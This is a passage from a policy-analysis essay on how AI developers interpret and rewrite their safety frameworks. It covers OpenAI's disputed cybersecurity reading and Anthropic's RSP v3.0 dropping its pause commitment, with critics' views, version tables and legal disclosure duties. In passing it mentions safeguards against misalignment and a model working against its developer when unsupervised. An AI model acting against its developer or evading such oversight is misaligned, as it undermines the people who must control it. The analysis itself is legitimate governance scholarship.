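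OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intention in the system card. Fortune explained that OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, since a model that can hack but needs constant supervision has fewer chances to work against its developer. But there was little of the usual evidence that the reading was honest. No earlier launch could show how OpenAI had applied the rule, because this was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model that needed it. Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to judge how autonomous the model was. The system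 card advertises the model's ability to take on long-running tasks, but also describes people steering it while it works.

OpenAI's reading will be more convincing if the company follows it when it is inconvenient. A later model with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy would need the safeguards under either side's interpretation. In July 2026, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models used on a large scale inside the company.

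Developers usually settle ambiguities in their rules themselves. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised to clarify them in the next update. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A developer could adopt a similar rule and follow the stricter reading until it has amended the text. This would sometimes impose a safeguard that nobody intended, but it would also give the developer a reason to look for ambiguities before a launch.

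### The promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed more than either of these disputes did. Until then, the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause training a model if it was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not ready.

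Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. It turned stronger measures, such as security that could defeat state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the industry, and it dropped the general promise to pause.

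That promise had always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version was broader: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

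Anthropic had therefore stated in advance one reason that would justify relaxing its safeguards, and what it would owe the public if it did. Instead of using that clause, it changed the rule in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Because it changed the rule in anticipation, it did not have to show that the condition already held.

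### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He argues that the old policy was damaging the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thinks, done little for the public. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he does not believe anyone made an unreasonable call.

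This is unusual testimony, because Karnofsky says that the commitment produced the kind of pressure that commitments are supposed to guard against. A rule with severe consequences protects nobody if the developer never admits that the rule applies. The protection it gives is roughly

share of dangerous models admitted × chance of following through × share of harm prevented.

Suppose, with invented figures, that when admitting a model is dangerous means pausing, a developer admits it for 30% of its dangerous models, and that pausing prevents all the harm those models would do. When the consequences are milder, it admits it for 90%, but the milder response prevents only a fifth of the harm. If the developer always follows through, the strict rule prevents 30% of the total harm and the mild rule 18%, so greater candour does not make up for the weaker response. But if the developer would pause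 only one time in five, and otherwise rewrite the rule, the strict rule prevents 6%. The mild rule prevents more harm whenever the chance of a pause is below 60%.

Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy. He may be right, but how likely a developer is to follow through depends partly on its own choices. A developer that rewrites one promise also gives people less reason to believe the next. Anthropic could instead have relieved the pressure on its staff by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its requirement for outside review, described earlier, is much narrower.

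Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic could not have met the higher requirements alone. Staff generally understood these to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without a pause, perhaps of years, or something equivalent. Anthropic (2026), which announces version 3.0, cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that calls its highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

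He also thinks unattainable targets motivate people less. Working towards ASL-3 had brought many teams together to make the models hard to jailbreak. At the next level, the choice seemed to be between projects unlikely to succeed and general improvements that would never meet the standard. Version 3.0 therefore requires a public roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

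Karnofsky's remaining argument is for changing the rule early. If Anthropic had waited until a model was about to force a pause, rivals would have learned that developers drop commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. People also think more clearly about a rule when no launch depends on it.

Version 3.0 came early relative to the promise to pause, but late relative to AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote in its update log that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one for AI research. Anthropic had little to gain directly from the removal, because it was already taking both precautions that the threshold called for. But a critic could not have known from the timing alone that the change was harmless.

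### What the critics say Anthropic owes

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but still think that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collects their arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, once rebuked a sceptic who thought the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. He replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment to pause. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would stay there. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it would have wanted to know both where the lines were and whether they could move.

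Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says he has seen few specifics about who relied on which promise.

In Schelling's terms, Anthropic's policy was formally a vow, since the company could amend it. But to people who made plans based on what employees told them, it was closer to a promise, and nobody asked them to release the company from it. Anthropic could therefore be right to change its policy and still owe these people an explanation, or lose some of their trust.

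Critics also object that the competitive reasons were foreseeable. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz, recalls hearing from employees in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later did so, and people pointed to the scaling policy as the new reason for reassurance. Others had warned that competition would weaken any such commitment. A foreseeable reason can still be a good one, but it implies that the company had not thought the promise through or had not meant it as firmly as it sounded. The company's earlier judgment may have been the biased one, since a strict promise brought it credit in 2023 and required little of it until later.

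Anthropic's defenders reply that circumstances have changed. The researcher known as davidad argues that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led towards an agreement among many countries, but no longer make sense. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed this argument and said the company had misjudged how the policy environment would develop.

Habryka also says the employees who gave him these assurances have since become very rich. Other critics point out that Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stand to gain from the company's growth. These financial interests are a good reason to have somebody else check the argument, but they do not make it false. Many of the same people also had a stake in the company when they defended the strict version, though that stake was worth less then.

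Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of altering the policy just before a release. He writes that almost no one wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they had already thought unlikely and which, in Anthropic's view, would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer.

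They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither depends on what rivals do, so the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

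### Which reasons were new

Dating each reason gives a clearer picture than asking whether Anthropic was sincere.

| Reason for the change | What Anthropic had already written | New by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals may not follow | The escape clause, from 2023 | No, and the feared situation had not arisen |
| One company cannot meet the higher requirements | In 2025, that the required safeguards were "achievable" | Mostly not, since Anthropic says it foresaw the difficulty |
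| Governments have acted slowly | The original plan counted on cooperation with governments | Partly |
| Tests leave the danger ambiguous | In March 2025, that this might last for "a substantial period" | Partly: a large trial had also failed to settle it |
| Strict consequences distort assessments | Nothing comparable in the 2025 policies | Yes as a public reason, but only insiders can confirm it |

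Of the reasons given, the one about higher requirements fits the record least well. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that some later safeguards would likely be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. But in version 2.2, it wrote that it believed the required safeguards were achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have been thinking of ASL-3, the only higher level it had defined in detail, though the table that followed also required at least ASL-4 security at the highest research threshold. A reader in May 2025 could not have known that Anthropic had doubts about the higher requirements, or that Karnofsky had been pressing for three months to replace the whole approach.

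Most of the case for version 3.0 therefore rests on old facts that Anthropic came to weigh differently. Karnofsky similarly describes the rewrite as learning from design flaws, and denies that a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. Holton would allow this, since he counts an important mistake in the original reasoning as a ground for reconsidering. But anyone can claim to have found a mistake at any time. The best support for Anthropic's claim is its experience since May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards and then spent months failing to establish whether the danger was real.

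### Who approved it, and who now has to prove what

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officials decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, so they can propose changes to the standard they apply. No outside body has to review the proposal, though Karnofsky did show drafts to people for private comment. The company also commissions a yearly outside review, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

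The rewrite also moved the burden of proof. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors' safeguards were weaker. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Under version 3.0, it will delay development to meet the stricter standard if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will match its competitors' safety if it has "strong evidence" that every frontier competitor can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

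Anthropic warns in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Before February, not knowing what rivals were doing gave it no grounds to relax its safeguards, but now the same uncertainty leaves it free to proceed with the weaker ones. A lack of evidence came to support the opposite decision in much the same way on the night before Challenger's launch.

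### Whether the revisions run one way

If a developer's revisions always make its rules easier to satisfy, each revision deserves less trust, even when the stated reason is good. Anthropic's record is mixed, as shown by the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and by earlier versions of the policy.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gap between full assessments; ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI research; Anthropic must make the case that a model is far enough below each threshold |
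| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Standard excludes insiders with access to the weights | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; state-proof security only recommended | Regular risk reports, which also cover some internal models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubled productivity among researchers does not meet the research threshold | None, though Anthropic confirms that it may pause voluntarily |
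| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons requires a model to substitute for scarce experts | The same threshold covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far worse |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

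Since version 2.1, most changes that loosened the policy have concerned when Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards or stop, while most that tightened it have concerned what Anthropic must publish and who may examine it. Outsiders can now see more of what Anthropic does, but the policy binds it less to act on what they might find. That could be a sensible trade if governments or customers act on what they learn, but it gives less protection if they don't.

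Some changes that look suspicious hold up when checked. In the February survey, the median respondent thought Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity. About five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic ruled out a reading of its threshold under which doubled productivity might have been enough. But version 3.0 already referred to compressing two years of "AI progress" into one, and version 2.2 had defined the equivalent threshold by how fast models improved. This earlier wording supports Anthropic's reading. OpenAI lacked such evidence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

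It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes a threshold easier or harder to reach. In version 2.2, doubling the pace of progress meant effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, growing by a factor of about 35², or roughly 1,000, in a year. In version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a baseline factor of 9 a year, which gives 9², or 81. On these figures, the threshold is far easier to reach. But Anthropic now also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, which could make the threshold harder to reach. Until Anthropic states the baseline it is using, outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

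Version 3.4 narrowed this threshold again, to exclude a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, which a constant pace would not show. The change took effect on 8 July, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by a week later. Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met in November.

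Anthropic made one early revision after breaching its existing rule. In 2024, it disclosed in its update log that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The timing is as suspicious as JPMorgan's, but Anthropic published the breach together with the new rule, so readers could judge the explanation.

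### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union both require developers to explain such changes. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, must keep a changelog of how and why they updated their frameworks, with a version number and date. They must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. Neither requires anyone outside the company to accept the reasons before the change takes effect.

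These duties may not apply to the commitments people care about most. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, and Williams and Freund note that it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. If that document is the legal framework, Anthropic could weaken a promise that appears only in its scaling policy without owing California a justification. A developer can also describe a new reading of a rule as a clarification. OpenAI published its reading of the cybersecurity rule, but a company that believes it has changed nothing will not think it has a material modification to justify.

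SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but it also makes the rule a weak defence against rationalization, because someone who is rationalizing believes what they write, and a plausible argument will often look reasonable.

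Readers can seldom detect a rationalization from the published justification alone. The reasons in Anthropic's May 2025 changelog are coherent, but they don't show whether the approaching launch influenced the decision. A long explanation can also leave things out. Williams and Freund point out that in version 3.0 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories without explaining why. Anthropic's update log offers marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for version 3.0, where a comparison would have been more useful.

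Publication helps more when readers can compare explanations. They can see the tension between "achievable" in 2025 and "difficult or impossible" in 2026 only because Anthropic published both and kept the old versions online. A developer that has to justify every change must either stay consistent or explain why it changed its mind, and each new explanation gives critics more to check.

The deadlines in both regimes fall after the developer has decided. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that people who must justify a decision they have already made mostly defend it. Publishing a draft 30 days before it took effect would give critics a chance to influence the outcome. The draft would be even more useful if the developer had to state when it first considered the change, which facts were new since the previous version, and whether any model then in training or awaiting release would have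 failed the old rule. In May 2025, outsiders would have learned more about the insider footnote from an answer to that last question than from the two arguments Anthropic gave.
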